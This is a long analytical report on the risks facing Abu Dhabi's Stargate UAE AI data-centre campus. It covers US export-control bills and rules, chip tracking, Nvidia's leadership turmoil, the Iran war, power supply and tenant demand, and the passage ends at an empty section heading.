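The restrictions in the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it, cover any buyer that is located in a country of concern or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. They would therefore cover an Abu Dhabi branch of a Chinese company, but not G42. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The secretary of state could add others only if they were on the US arms-embargo list on 1 January 2026. The UAE was not on it, so extending the ban to the UAE would require a new law.

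The same text could make the campus's access to chips more secure. It would exempt "trusted" American companies from the licence requirement for chips they continue to own and control abroad, except in Macau and countries on the arms-embargo list. OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft can already send chips to the UAE without a licence, but only because BIS put them on a list that it can edit. An exemption in law would be harder to remove. Faisal's summary of the negotiated bill does not mention the exemption, and it may have been dropped.

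G42 would gain less, even if it became an American company as BIS wants. A trusted company may not install most of its computing power outside the United States. G42 would therefore have to own at least as much computing power in America as it owns abroad, a stricter test than its promise to match its Emirati data centres with American investment. The bill would also require BIS to consider extending the exemption to allied countries, but it defines these by a list as it stood on 1 January 2026, six months before the UAE joined the relevant group.

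### How chip tracking would work

The Chip Security Act is the only one of the three that would affect the campus directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered for the House defence bill, covers data-centre AI chips exported to any foreign country. Within a year of the law's passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for them. The text allows several kinds:

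- Inspectors could visit the data centre periodically and count the chips.
- An American company, or another that the commerce secretary considers reliable, could certify periodically that every chip is accounted for.
- Software could check each chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server.

The software check uses a chip's response time to calculate how far away it could be. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Dubai within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres and could be in Abu Dhabi but not in China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because congestion can also cause delay. An operator would then need repeated checks or a physical inspection.

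Certification might be the easiest choice at Stargate UAE because OpenAI and Oracle will run the site. To certify the chips, an American company would have to keep secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. G42 could do the same for chips it runs itself only if the commerce secretary judged it reliable. Otherwise, G42 would need inspections or location checks.

None of this would let Washington switch off the campus. Under the text, the department would not have to require a "kill switch" or any other feature that could impair a chip. But the text would allow officials to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would give them more direct evidence about G42's clusters than the company's summaries.

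If the bill passed in December 2026, the final rule would be due a year later. Chips for the first 200 MW should be in place by then, but most of those for the rest of Stargate UAE would probably arrive under the new rule. The commerce secretary could ask for stricter checks in some regions than in others, or waive the requirement if it hurt American competitiveness. Abu Dhabi might benefit, since under the bill the department would consider whether tracked chips could qualify for looser export controls.

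Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November that "neocloud" customers outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, Faisal reported. The software can track processors for US government audits. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Core42, G42's cloud business, looks like one, although Nvidia may define the term differently.

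### Why the MATCH Act matters only indirectly

The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. The April version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would first press allied suppliers to copy American controls. If they did not within 240 days, the United States would apply its own controls to their machines, for example by restricting the American parts inside them. Negotiators later cut the deadline to 150 days, according to Faisal. The companies most affected are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

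Abu Dhabi buys finished chips, so the MATCH Act would not affect its orders. In the long run, though, the bill could weaken one argument for selling to the Gulf. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that refusing to sell would push the region towards Chinese suppliers. If the bill worked, China's factories would make fewer advanced chips and have fewer to export.

### The November rule on remote use

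A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. While Congress negotiated, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap in its rules. It announced a rule against such rentals on 15 November, three days after Huang resigned, and the rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

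According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Whether the chips need a licence under this rule therefore depends on the data centre's customers.

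Suppose Core42 sells computing in Abu Dhabi to three customers:

- An Indian hospital group with no Chinese owner would not count towards the limit.
- The Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker would count, because its ultimate parent is in China.
- An Emirati reseller that passes its capacity to a Chinese AI laboratory would probably count too, because the rule covers computing provided "for" Chinese companies as well as "to" them.

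If the last two customers together used a significant amount of computing, Nvidia would need a licence to send more chips to that data centre. G42's July exemption would probably not help, since it does not override restrictions on particular uses of chips. Core42 would risk the whole site's supply by keeping these two customers. It would be safer to refuse them, or at least to limit what they can rent and check who owns every large client.

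The rule creates more work for G42 than for OpenAI. G42 wants to sell AI services across a region of about four billion people, where many companies have Chinese owners or partners. OpenAI is the planned tenant for all of Stargate UAE, so that project doesn't depend on finding such clients. An American cloud company that leased part of the other 4 GW might also have to monitor its Chinese customers. The rule also gives legal weight to the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China, because breaking that promise by renting out computing power could now interrupt chip deliveries.

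The rule also restored licence requirements for three groups of countries, including D:4, which the UAE had left in July. It extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand on the grounds of diversion risk. Buyers in these five countries are exempt if they have an American headquarters or parent company and the exporter reports the sale.

These choices are the best evidence so far of how the administration treats third countries when it is under pressure. During the scandal it tightened control over Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, and four other countries, but did not add the UAE. The rule was probably not a response to the scandal alone, since the law firm Wiley called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Still, it gave officials an easy opportunity to put the UAE back under the old restrictions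 if they wanted to.

### Could chips or computing leak from Abu Dhabi?

Critics of the UAE's access to U.S. chips first cite G42's past dealings with Huawei and its reported transfers of technology to China. Because G42 changed sides for commercial reasons, it could in principle do so again.

The Megaspeed case gives them a newer argument. A letter from Warren and Senator Chris Coons, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), says the Singapore company has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. That is close to the $5.2 billion that servers and networks for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would cost at typical prices. The Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Warren and Coons complained that officials reportedly knew of concerns about the company but did not cut off its chip supply.

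If that is right, American officials failed to police a large buyer in a friendly country. In another letter, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, accuse the Commerce Department of approving Chinese buyers with no physical presence at their listed addresses, and blame a "profound lack of due diligence" (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Both letters come from the president's opponents and rely largely on press reports, but Republicans have the same worry. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator, said Congress must ensure that China cannot get advanced chips "through the back door", AsiaOne reported.

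The July rule strengthens this argument, because BIS no longer reviews G42's purchases in advance and may learn of a problem only after delivery.

In July, the Commerce Department justified the UAE's new status by citing the country's commitment to preventing diversion and its help in the war against Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, objected that being a good partner against Iran did not prove the UAE could keep a data centre secure. He is right that the two are different. The UAE's help in the war explains why Washington wanted to reward it, but is little evidence of who might log in to the computers.

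The security arrangements are a better answer. American companies will operate Stargate UAE, and G42 has been building a system to let US officials check how its clusters are used. Physical smuggling also looks harder there than at a trading company that resells servers. A GB300 rack needs liquid cooling and draws as much power as dozens of homes, so a thief would need another specialised data centre to run it. Inspectors could count the racks because they would know where the site is.

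Remote use is the more realistic danger, because a Chinese customer could secretly use the chips through a reseller without any chip being moved. Location tracking would not detect this, so the only safeguard would be good records of customers and their owners. It is still unclear how much of G42's records American officials see.

### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

Senator Warren objects that Abu Dhabi may have bought its access. MGX, the Emirati state-backed fund, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, a digital currency. Its issuer, World Liberty Financial, has ties to Trump's family. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs MGX and controls G42.

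USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. An issuer normally takes a dollar for each token, invests the money in safe assets such as government debt and keeps the interest. If $2 billion in tokens stayed outstanding for a year and the issuer earned 4%, it would make $80 million. The company's actual earnings may be quite different, but this interest makes a large customer valuable to a new stablecoin issuer even if the customer never buys a share in the company.

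Warren called the July rule "corrupt" on the day it appeared, because it promised favourable review of MGX's applications. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, a republished CNBC report, she also said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty. She put Trump's gain from that deal at $263 million, citing his financial disclosure. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman from California, said it looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme", The Jerusalem Post reported.

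The White House denied any conflict of interest. CNBC's report, which included no reply from MGX, G42 or World Liberty, noted that nothing in the rule shows the financial dealings influenced the decision. An export rule is unlikely to mention an improper motive, so this does little to clear the administration. Messages showing who asked for the sentence about MGX, and when, would be much better evidence.

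Some facts do not fit the charge well. MGX, whose use of the stablecoin prompted the complaint, received only a promise of favourable review, while G42 received a temporary exemption and eight American companies received permanent ones. The administration also had public reasons for the upgrade, including the war and Emirati investment in America. But it could have had private motives as well, and Warren's allegation about the 49% stake concerns Sheikh Tahnoun himself, who stood to gain from the treatment of both Emirati companies. The facts public in early December showed that Trump had an obvious conflict of interest, but did not show a bargain.

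This dispute began months before the Nvidia scandal and does not depend on it, but the scandal could draw more attention to it. In July, Warren asked for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler to testify about the UAE rule. Her committee now expects Lutnick on 17 December to answer questions about Nvidia, and she could also ask him about MGX. From January, when Democrats take control of Congress, their committees will also be able to demand documents.

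The largest risk to the campus from this quarrel may come after January 2029, when a new president takes office. Builders are unlikely to have finished the remaining 4 GW by then. A president who believed that Abu Dhabi had bought its permission would have a political reason to withdraw it, and could do so without Congress.

### How much the president's support is worth

Those who think the campus is safe argue that the executive branch, not Congress, decides who gets the chips. This is largely correct for sales to the UAE. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block certain licences, but only for countries of concern. To stop sales to Abu Dhabi, lawmakers would need to pass a separate law. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

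Trump's record suggests he would rather sell chips than withhold them. In December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips, one generation older than Blackwell, to China in return for a share of the revenue. According to Wyden and Neal, the chips travelled from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, the government collected a 25% tariff on them, and Nvidia then exported them to China under licence. The two Democrats call this an unconstitutional export tax. Since Trump was willing to sell to China on those terms, he is unlikely to cut off the UAE, a military partner, because some computing might reach China.

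Trump's support for Huang's return fits this pattern. He evidently did not think the scandal was a reason to weaken Nvidia. But that support does not necessarily extend to the company's Gulf customers. Between Huang's resignation and his return, the administration issued the rule on remote use, and Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. He can want a strong Nvidia under Huang and still prefer its chips to go to American data centres.

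The Commerce Department may not make the final decision on restricting the UAE. BIS said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to announce its own rule. BIS may just have wanted to credit its partners, or the White House may have taken over chip policy while Lutnick and his department were under scrutiny. If it did, G42's good relations with Commerce officials will help it less when its exemption comes up for renewal.

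Trump's help for Huang also carries political risk. On 24 November the senior Democrats on four House committees asked Trump for all of the administration's communications with Nvidia's board. Among Republicans, Pat Harrigan of North Carolina called the reinstatement a mistake, and Senator Kevin Cramer said, half in jest, that Huang might need a "babysitter". Officials accused of favouring Nvidia have a reason to look strict elsewhere, including toward the UAE.

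G42 would be a convenient target for new restrictions. Officials could demand fuller customer records or more American ownership before renewing its exemption, or let the exemption lapse in April. OpenAI and Oracle could still import chips for Stargate UAE under their own approvals, so the administration could satisfy some of its critics without stopping the campus. A full ban is much less likely than tougher terms for G42 because it would hurt the American companies that Washington wants to help.

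## How the Nvidia risk compares with war, electricity and demand

The war with Iran had changed the plans for the campus by September 2026, but the Nvidia turmoil had changed nothing visible there by early December. The campus also needs about a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now, and it needs customers for 4 GW that nobody has publicly agreed to rent. A shortage of Nvidia chips would do the most harm at Stargate UAE, the only part of the campus that has data halls.

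### How the war changed the plan

Iran responded to American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March 2026 the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted, according to a Reuters report of 11 September in The Straits Times. A strike on the campus could therefore keep computers out of use for longer than a late delivery from Nvidia would.

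In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The video included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. Air defences around the base may help protect the campus, but the base also attracts fire.

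On 17 May a drone started a fire in a generator at Barakah, Abu Dhabi's nuclear power station. The UAE blamed pro-Iran militants in Iraq, according to an AFP report (Space War, *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*). One of the four reactors lost its outside electricity supply and had to rely on emergency generators. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency later found the response effective (World Nuclear News, *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective*, 2026). Each reactor can produce 1.4 GW, more than the announced size of Stargate UAE, so an attacker could disrupt the campus without striking it.

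Emirati officials had begun to review their AI plans soon after the first attacks. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by September the UAE was revising the design of the whole 5 GW project. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Some buildings might go underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains, which are mostly in the north and north-east. The new design also includes equipment to intercept and jam drones and missiles. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection.

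Reuters' sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, some of whom had heard about the Emirati deliberations second-hand. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes would affect cost and timing. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" against security and resilience standards. That reply is consistent with the report, because builders can keep the first phase on schedule while planners revise the rest.

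Spreading out the campus would limit the damage from any one attack. If the remaining 4 GW were split across eight 500 MW sites, losing one would remove an eighth of that capacity. But each site would need its own high-voltage connection, cooling plant, backup generators and air defences, which would cost more than equipping a single site. Several smaller sites can handle users' queries about as well as one large site, but training a very large model across them is harder because the links between sites are slower than those inside a building.

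Putting the chips underground does not protect the cooling plant, which has to be on the surface to release their heat into the open air. If a drone destroyed the plant, the operator would have to switch off the undamaged machines below.

The American companies have said little in public about the war, and most of it is reassuring. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June thought major companies "aren't going to walk away" from investment in the Gulf. In October Nvidia said its plans for the region had not changed, according to Combs. Such statements don't commit a company to anything. Amazon's actions are better evidence, because after the attacks on its own buildings it agreed to provide up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia's first AI zone by 2028, according to الاقتصادية. Still, it would take 80 commitments of that size to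 fill the 4 GW in Abu Dhabi that lacks tenants.

The military danger continued during the Nvidia turmoil. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, and Iran and the United States exchanged strikes again around the start of September. Around the time Huang resigned, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted an American radar system in Bahrain, according to Al-Monitor's podcast episode *What Nvidia fallout means for Middle East tech plans*. When he returned, Iran was still insisting on seven conditions for the United States (Al-Monitor's *Nvidia’s Huang returns as Gulf chip scrutiny mounts*).

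### A quarter of the country's electricity

Zanon estimated that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand. The estimate is easy to reproduce:

- A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 5 GW uses 43,800 gigawatt-hours, or 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh).
- The whole country used 173 TWh in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030*.
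- 43.8 divided by 173 is 25%.

The real share would be lower if the machines were sometimes idle, and higher if the 5 GW covers only the computing equipment. In that case, adding Epoch AI's allowance of 20% to 40% for cooling and electrical losses would raise it to 30% to 35%.

The scheduled parts of the campus would need much less electricity. At full load, the first 200 MW would use 1.75 TWh a year, or 1% of national demand, and all of Stargate UAE would use 8.8 TWh, or 5%.

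The May 2025 plan promised nuclear, solar and gas power. The main sources are at very different stages:

| Source | Size | Status | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah nuclear plant | 5.6 GW, about 40 TWh a year | Running | Already supplies about a fifth of national demand |
| Al Dhafra gas plant | 1 GW | Under construction, due by May 2027 | Data centres |
| Solar and battery project at Al Wathba | A steady 1 GW | In development | The grid, including AI data centres |
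| Al Nouf gas plant | Up to 3.3 GW | Planned | The grid as a whole |

Barakah's entire output would not quite cover the full campus, according to figures in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). Other customers already use that power, and they would have to replace whatever the campus took, probably with electricity from gas. Barakah is still an advantage. Karen Young, an energy researcher at Columbia University, told MEED that the UAE's leaders had been "extremely prescient" to invest in nuclear power years ago.

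The gas plant at Al Dhafra is the most certain new supply of electricity. TAQA, Abu Dhabi's main utility company, said in a statement on Zawya that it has arranged the finance and started building. The plant will cost about 3.6 billion dirhams (just under $1 billion), while a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $38 billion, so a lack of money for power stations is unlikely to delay the campus.

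Time could be a bigger problem. TAQA signed the contract to sell the plant's electricity in April 2025, and Enerdata's *Ansaldo Energia will provide gas turbines for a 1 GW project* gives May 2027 as the latest opening date. That is about two years, compared with a year and a half for one of Khazna's halls. The first 200 MW will have to rely on existing power plants for its first few months, which should be manageable for so small a load.

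Solar power can run a data centre at night only with many extra panels and batteries. Supplying a steady 1 GW takes 24 gigawatt-hours a day. To generate that, the Al Wathba project has 5.2 GW of panels, which must produce the equivalent of about 4.6 hours at full output each day. Its batteries hold 19 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply 1 GW for 19 hours without sun. The National's *Mega clean energy projects to boost AI and data centre growth* (2025) put the cost at $6 billion, about six times the cost of the gas plant, excluding fuel.

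The UAE had 6.8 GW of renewable capacity at the end of 2024 and aims for 19.8 GW by 2030, according to The National (2025). If the extra 13 GW were all solar, with batteries in the same proportion as at Al Wathba, it would supply a steady 2.5 GW, or half of what the campus needs.

The three new plants in the table add up to 5.3 GW, slightly more than the campus would need, but they also have to serve other customers. Before the campus was planned, Abu Dhabi's electricity buyer, EWEC, expected its peak load to grow by about 5 GW between 2022 and 2029, to 21.6 GW, according to the energy newsletter MEES. The campus would roughly double that growth. EWEC said in a statement on Zawya that it needs another 9.3 GW of gas capacity by 2030, but this includes extending the life of existing plants, so some of it will only keep the total from falling.

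The redesign makes planning harder because engineers cannot finish the power lines until they know where the data centres will be. The energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, was already worried about the grid the month of the launch.

In remarks that Argus Media reported in May 2025, he said there were "not enough plans or investments" to replace older networks.

American tenants face another obstacle. Elsewhere, a large cloud company usually signs a 15-year contract with an independent developer, which uses the contract to finance a new wind or solar farm. Wood Mackenzie found that Emirati rules do not allow such contracts, so a tenant with climate targets has to buy certificates or generate power on its own site. The government could remove this obstacle by changing the rules.

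Electricity is therefore unlikely to hold back Stargate UAE much. It could delay the other 4 GW if EWEC orders power plants too late, but EWEC has little reason to order them before the campus has tenants.

### Who has agreed to use the campus

OpenAI is the only named tenant, and the launch statement for Stargate UAE gave neither the length of a lease nor a minimum payment.

Microsoft looks like the most likely next customer. In May 2025 SemiAnalysis described it as G42's biggest customer and first in line for the new chips. Microsoft's investment in the UAE includes a 200 MW expansion through Khazna, according to the same Chambers guide to the power industry. Khazna already had 25 data centres in the country in 2025, Petroleum Economist reported, so the expansion may not be on the campus.

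OpenAI's use of its gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will depend on what it can afford. It has contracted to spend more than $150 billion with Oracle at two sites in Texas and New Mexico, according to SemiAnalysis. Those sites have 2.7 GW of computing between them, so the spending comes to about $55 billion per gigawatt. On similar terms, Stargate UAE would add about $55 billion to OpenAI's commitments, including about $11 billion for the first 200 MW.

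SemiAnalysis also estimates that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, OpenAI could easily pay for its computing capacity in Abu Dhabi. But this is close to a best case, because OpenAI also needs chips for research and for free ChatGPT users. If its revenue fell short of expectations, it could save the most by postponing halls that G42 has not yet built.

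الاقتصادية reports that OpenAI has cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the brand from newer projects. The Abu Dhabi project has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase too. There is no sign of a cut in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI says it is making good progress. The company also has reasons to treat the UAE better than other countries, since the first halls are nearly complete and its main investors include state-backed ones from the Gulf.

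Forecasts for the region suggest little demand for the other 4 GW this decade. Wood Mackenzie expects all data centres in the UAE to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. The increase would be enough to run about 340 MW at full load, which would cover the first 200 MW and little else. This forecast deserves some caution, because it wrongly describes Stargate UAE as a $1.5 billion venture between Microsoft and G42. But Strategy&'s *The gigawatt bubble* also forecasts that data-centre capacity in all six Gulf monarchies will reach only 4 GW "or more" within five years. The UAE campus and the Saudi company Humain's plans alone come to more than 11 GW. Strategy& warns that companies could overbuild and be left with assets nobody needs.

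Local companies are more confident. Khazna said in September that it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence because of the war, and that the first 200 MW would open in the fourth quarter. Khazna has capacity to sell, so its assurance is weaker evidence than a signed lease would be. Bardsley (2026) noted in *Will demand for data centres continue growing amid the AI boom?* that some analysts expect demand to level out in the coming years.

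Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, thinks Western cloud companies will probably spread their data centres more widely to reduce their risk. He said in a Bloomberg report carried by الاقتصادية that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but that without long-term commitments from those companies the projects could become high-tech property without servers.

Abu Dhabi's main attraction is quick access to land and power while American developers wait for grid connections. Some of those developers are avoiding the wait by generating their own power. OpenAI's Texas site will run on more than 500 gas engines of its own. SemiAnalysis puts the typical cost of such an off-grid power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt, a small part of the cost of the data centre. As more American sites do this, their owners have less reason to build in the Gulf.

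### Which risk threatens which part

The five risks fall on different parts of the campus:

| Risk | Part most exposed | Likely effect | Evidence of an effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia turmoil | Stargate UAE, which has chosen Nvidia's chips | Delay | None public; Nvidia is re-examining some shipments in Taiwan |
| US export controls | Chips that G42 buys for itself after 6 April 2027 | Delay, or a smaller role for G42; a full ban would stop new deliveries | The first chips arrived a year after the May 2025 agreement, but the halls were not ready for them |
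| War | All of it; the first phase has a known location | Delay and higher costs; a direct hit could stop work or service | Officials are redesigning the campus, according to Reuters' sources; no known damage to the site |
| Electricity | The 4 GW beyond Stargate UAE | Delay | None public |
| Demand | The same 4 GW, then the later halls of Stargate UAE | Fewer data centres | No announced tenant after 18 months; OpenAI has cut other foreign sites |

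The Nvidia risk is the most immediate of these for halls waiting for equipment, but demand and war matter more over the life of the project. Late chips would leave a finished hall empty for some months, whereas G42 would have little reason to build a hall without a tenant.

Trouble at Nvidia would also affect the campus's competitors. A cloud company choosing between Abu Dhabi and Texas would wait for the same GPUs in either place, so a general shortage would give it no reason to prefer Texas. Iranian missiles, US export rules and Trump's threatened tax on foreign data centres would count against Abu Dhabi alone.

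## What Emirati officials and investors said and did

G42 had more at stake in Nvidia's crisis than almost any other Emirati company, but neither its chief executive, Peng Xiao, nor the UAE's minister of state for AI, Omar Al Olama, appears to have commented publicly. A Dubai property developer did speak up for Huang. Emirati investors also have money in AI ventures linked to Nvidia, so the company's troubles could cost them money even if every chip reached the campus on time.

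### G42's message before the scandal

On 26 October, three days before the first report about Huang, Peng Xiao told the Dubai AI Festival that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). By intelligence he meant the work of AI models, which data centres produce using electricity and can send abroad over cables at almost no cost. Aletihad's *الرئيس التنفيذي لمجموعة «G42»: الإمارات تتجه من تصدير الطاقة* (2026) ("G42 chief executive: the UAE moves from exporting energy") carried the same argument on 29 October, citing the country's computing capacity and growing worldwide demand.

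Talal Al Kaissi of G42 had already talked about turning the UAE from an exporter of energy into an exporter of AI technology at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Group 42 and OpenAI Executives Chart U.S.-U.A.E. AI/Tech Relationship at GITEX*. The account is undated but seems to describe the 2025 fair.

The government has not adopted the idea as a target. EconoTimes noted that the official goal concerns domestic AI use. Under a framework from April 2026, the government aims to have AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, working in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

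It is also unclear how much of the export income would stay in the country. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI will sell the AI services and G42 will provide the computing capacity. If an Indian company pays OpenAI for answers produced in Abu Dhabi, G42 earns only what OpenAI pays for that capacity.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, was just as confident that month. *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says* (Combs, 2026) quotes him calling the partnership with the United States "stronger and more determined than ever". The article appeared on 20 October and was about the regional conflict, so it doesn't show what he thought of Nvidia's troubles in November.

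### What they said during and after it

Hussain Sajwani, founder of the Dubai property company Damac, and Prince Khaled bin Alwaleed, a Saudi investor, both said that losing Huang would be a mistake. The National's *Gulf business leaders rally behind Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reported their views on 12 November, while Nvidia's board was weighing Huang's future. Huang resigned the same day.

Sajwani has a business interest here. AFP's *‘The Donald of Dubai’* (2026) reported in June that he was putting billions of dollars into data centres and hoped to become the global leader in them. He is also close to Trump and attended his inauguration in 2025. But Damac is not one of the campus's announced partners, so his support for Huang is weak evidence of the mood at G42.

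The Emirati press could discuss the subject. The National belongs to a media company owned by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers. In the two weeks after Huang's resignation, it published Cabral's article warning about AI diplomacy and Essaid's more hopeful one. Officials who kept quiet probably did so by choice.

Peng Xiao spoke at length at this year's GITEX, two weeks after Huang's return. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reported his remarks on 7 December in *الإمارات تعمل على تطوير شبكات للذكاء الاصطناعي تمتد إلى الهند* (2026) ("The UAE is developing AI networks that extend to India"), which does not mention Nvidia. He said G42 had listed the types of job and the government's priorities in each sector, estimated how much computing each would need to become more productive, and concluded that the country had to build more capacity. He also expected the world's computing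 capacity to fall short of demand even if developers stopped training new models, because running the existing models takes so much of it.

He argued that the UAE could serve distant markets because its response times are short. He estimated that its data centres can reach nearly half of Africa in under 100 milliseconds, more than half of Europe in under 60 and Singapore in under 50. The Singapore figure is too low for a round trip, because Singapore is more than 5,800 kilometres away and light needs at least 58 milliseconds to travel there and back through optical fibre. He may have meant one direction only. The difference hardly matters for a chatbot, which takes much longer to write an answer.

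Peng Xiao also expected the cost of intelligence to equal the cost of energy eventually. At present, the equipment costs about ten times as much as the power. At the typical costs Epoch AI gives, servers and networks for one gigawatt cost $26 billion, or $5.2 billion a year if they last five years. A year's electricity for the same gigawatt would cost about $530 million at an assumed price of 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia's chips are the main part of the equipment cost, so his forecast can come true only if chips become far cheaper or last far longer. Until then, G42 is exposed to Nvidia's prices as well as its deliveries.

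One part of the speech points towards less dependence on Nvidia. Peng Xiao said that inference, or running models, is the most important use of data centres for spreading the benefits of AI. Cerebras, a chipmaker in which G42 owns a stake, has promoted its machines for inference alongside Nvidia's. According to Al Bayan's account, he did not draw that connection himself.

### MGX and the purchase of Aligned

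The campus is only one of Abu Dhabi's links to Nvidia. Others run through American data centres.

In July 2026 a group led by MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock completed its purchase of Aligned Data Centers, a US company, from Australia's Macquarie Asset Management and other investors. The deal valued Aligned at $40 billion, and the buyers committed another $5 billion to it, according to Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*. The group included the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which BlackRock, MGX and Microsoft set up in 2024 to finance data centres and their power supply. Nvidia joined that partnership in March 2025 and advises it on technology. It is unclear from Nvidia's membership alone whether it paid anything towards Aligned, or how much.

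The $40 billion is an enterprise value, which counts a company's debt as well as its owners' shares. MGX must have paid much less. For example, if lenders had supplied half the total and MGX a third of the rest, MGX would have paid about $6.7 billion.

Trouble at Nvidia would affect this investment slowly. Aligned builds data centres and leases them to tenants, who normally bring their own servers. A tenant waiting for GPUs might postpone its next lease, but would usually still owe rent on the space it already leased. A general fall in AI spending would hurt Aligned more, and a long crisis at Nvidia could contribute to one.

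The purchase may also help Abu Dhabi keep its promise to Washington to match its own data centres with investment in American ones. Most of the money went to buying existing facilities, which adds no capacity. The further $5 billion could pay for roughly 420 MW of new buildings, at Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except the computing equipment. The UAE could still reasonably count the whole purchase, since the promise also covers financing.

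### Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan

In August 2026 Nvidia also arranged a $500 billion pool for AI infrastructure with some of the world's largest financiers, as Khan (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class*. Huang said he had called six global financing companies and that none had turned him down. At a typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the pool could pay for about 13 GW of data centres, or more than two and a half campuses the size of Abu Dhabi's.

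Large asset managers invest on behalf of sovereign wealth funds, so Emirati funds could be exposed to the plan without being named in it. This does not show that any Emirati money is in the pool.

Huang had recruited the financiers himself, so his absence mattered more here than in the factories. On Nvidia's first earnings call without him, Colette Kress promised investors that the company would be "disciplined in how we commit capital", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *‘Business as Usual’* (2026). She did not announce a retreat from the plan, but a more cautious Nvidia might fund fewer customers.

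Scarcer loans for GPU purchases could even help Abu Dhabi. A small cloud company may be unable to buy GPUs without outside finance, while G42 has wealthy state-backed shareholders. Some rival buyers would drop out, and the wait for chips might shorten. The benefit would disappear if lenders lost confidence in AI as a whole, because OpenAI, the campus's only named tenant, also depends on outside money.

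### Nvidia shares and the local stock market

By 18 November, the revelations had wiped more than $700 billion off Nvidia's value, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. A fund with 0.1% of the shares would have lost more than $700 million on paper, though it could have recovered much of that when the price jumped on Huang's return.

Shareholding disclosures are too slow to show how investors behaved in those weeks. The SEC requires many large investors to list their American shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The lists due in mid-November gave holdings on 30 September, a month before the first report about Huang. The next lists are due in mid-February 2027 and will give holdings on 31 December. A fund could have sold Nvidia shares on 12 November and bought them back after Huang's return without either list showing the trades.

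The Abu Dhabi stock exchange is not a much better gauge of worry about the campus. G42, MGX and Mubadala are not listed there. G42's subsidiary Presight is, but it sells data analysis and AI software, mostly to governments and large organisations. A fall in its share price could as easily reflect a lost contract or a global fall in technology shares as fear about GPUs for Stargate UAE.

### OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi

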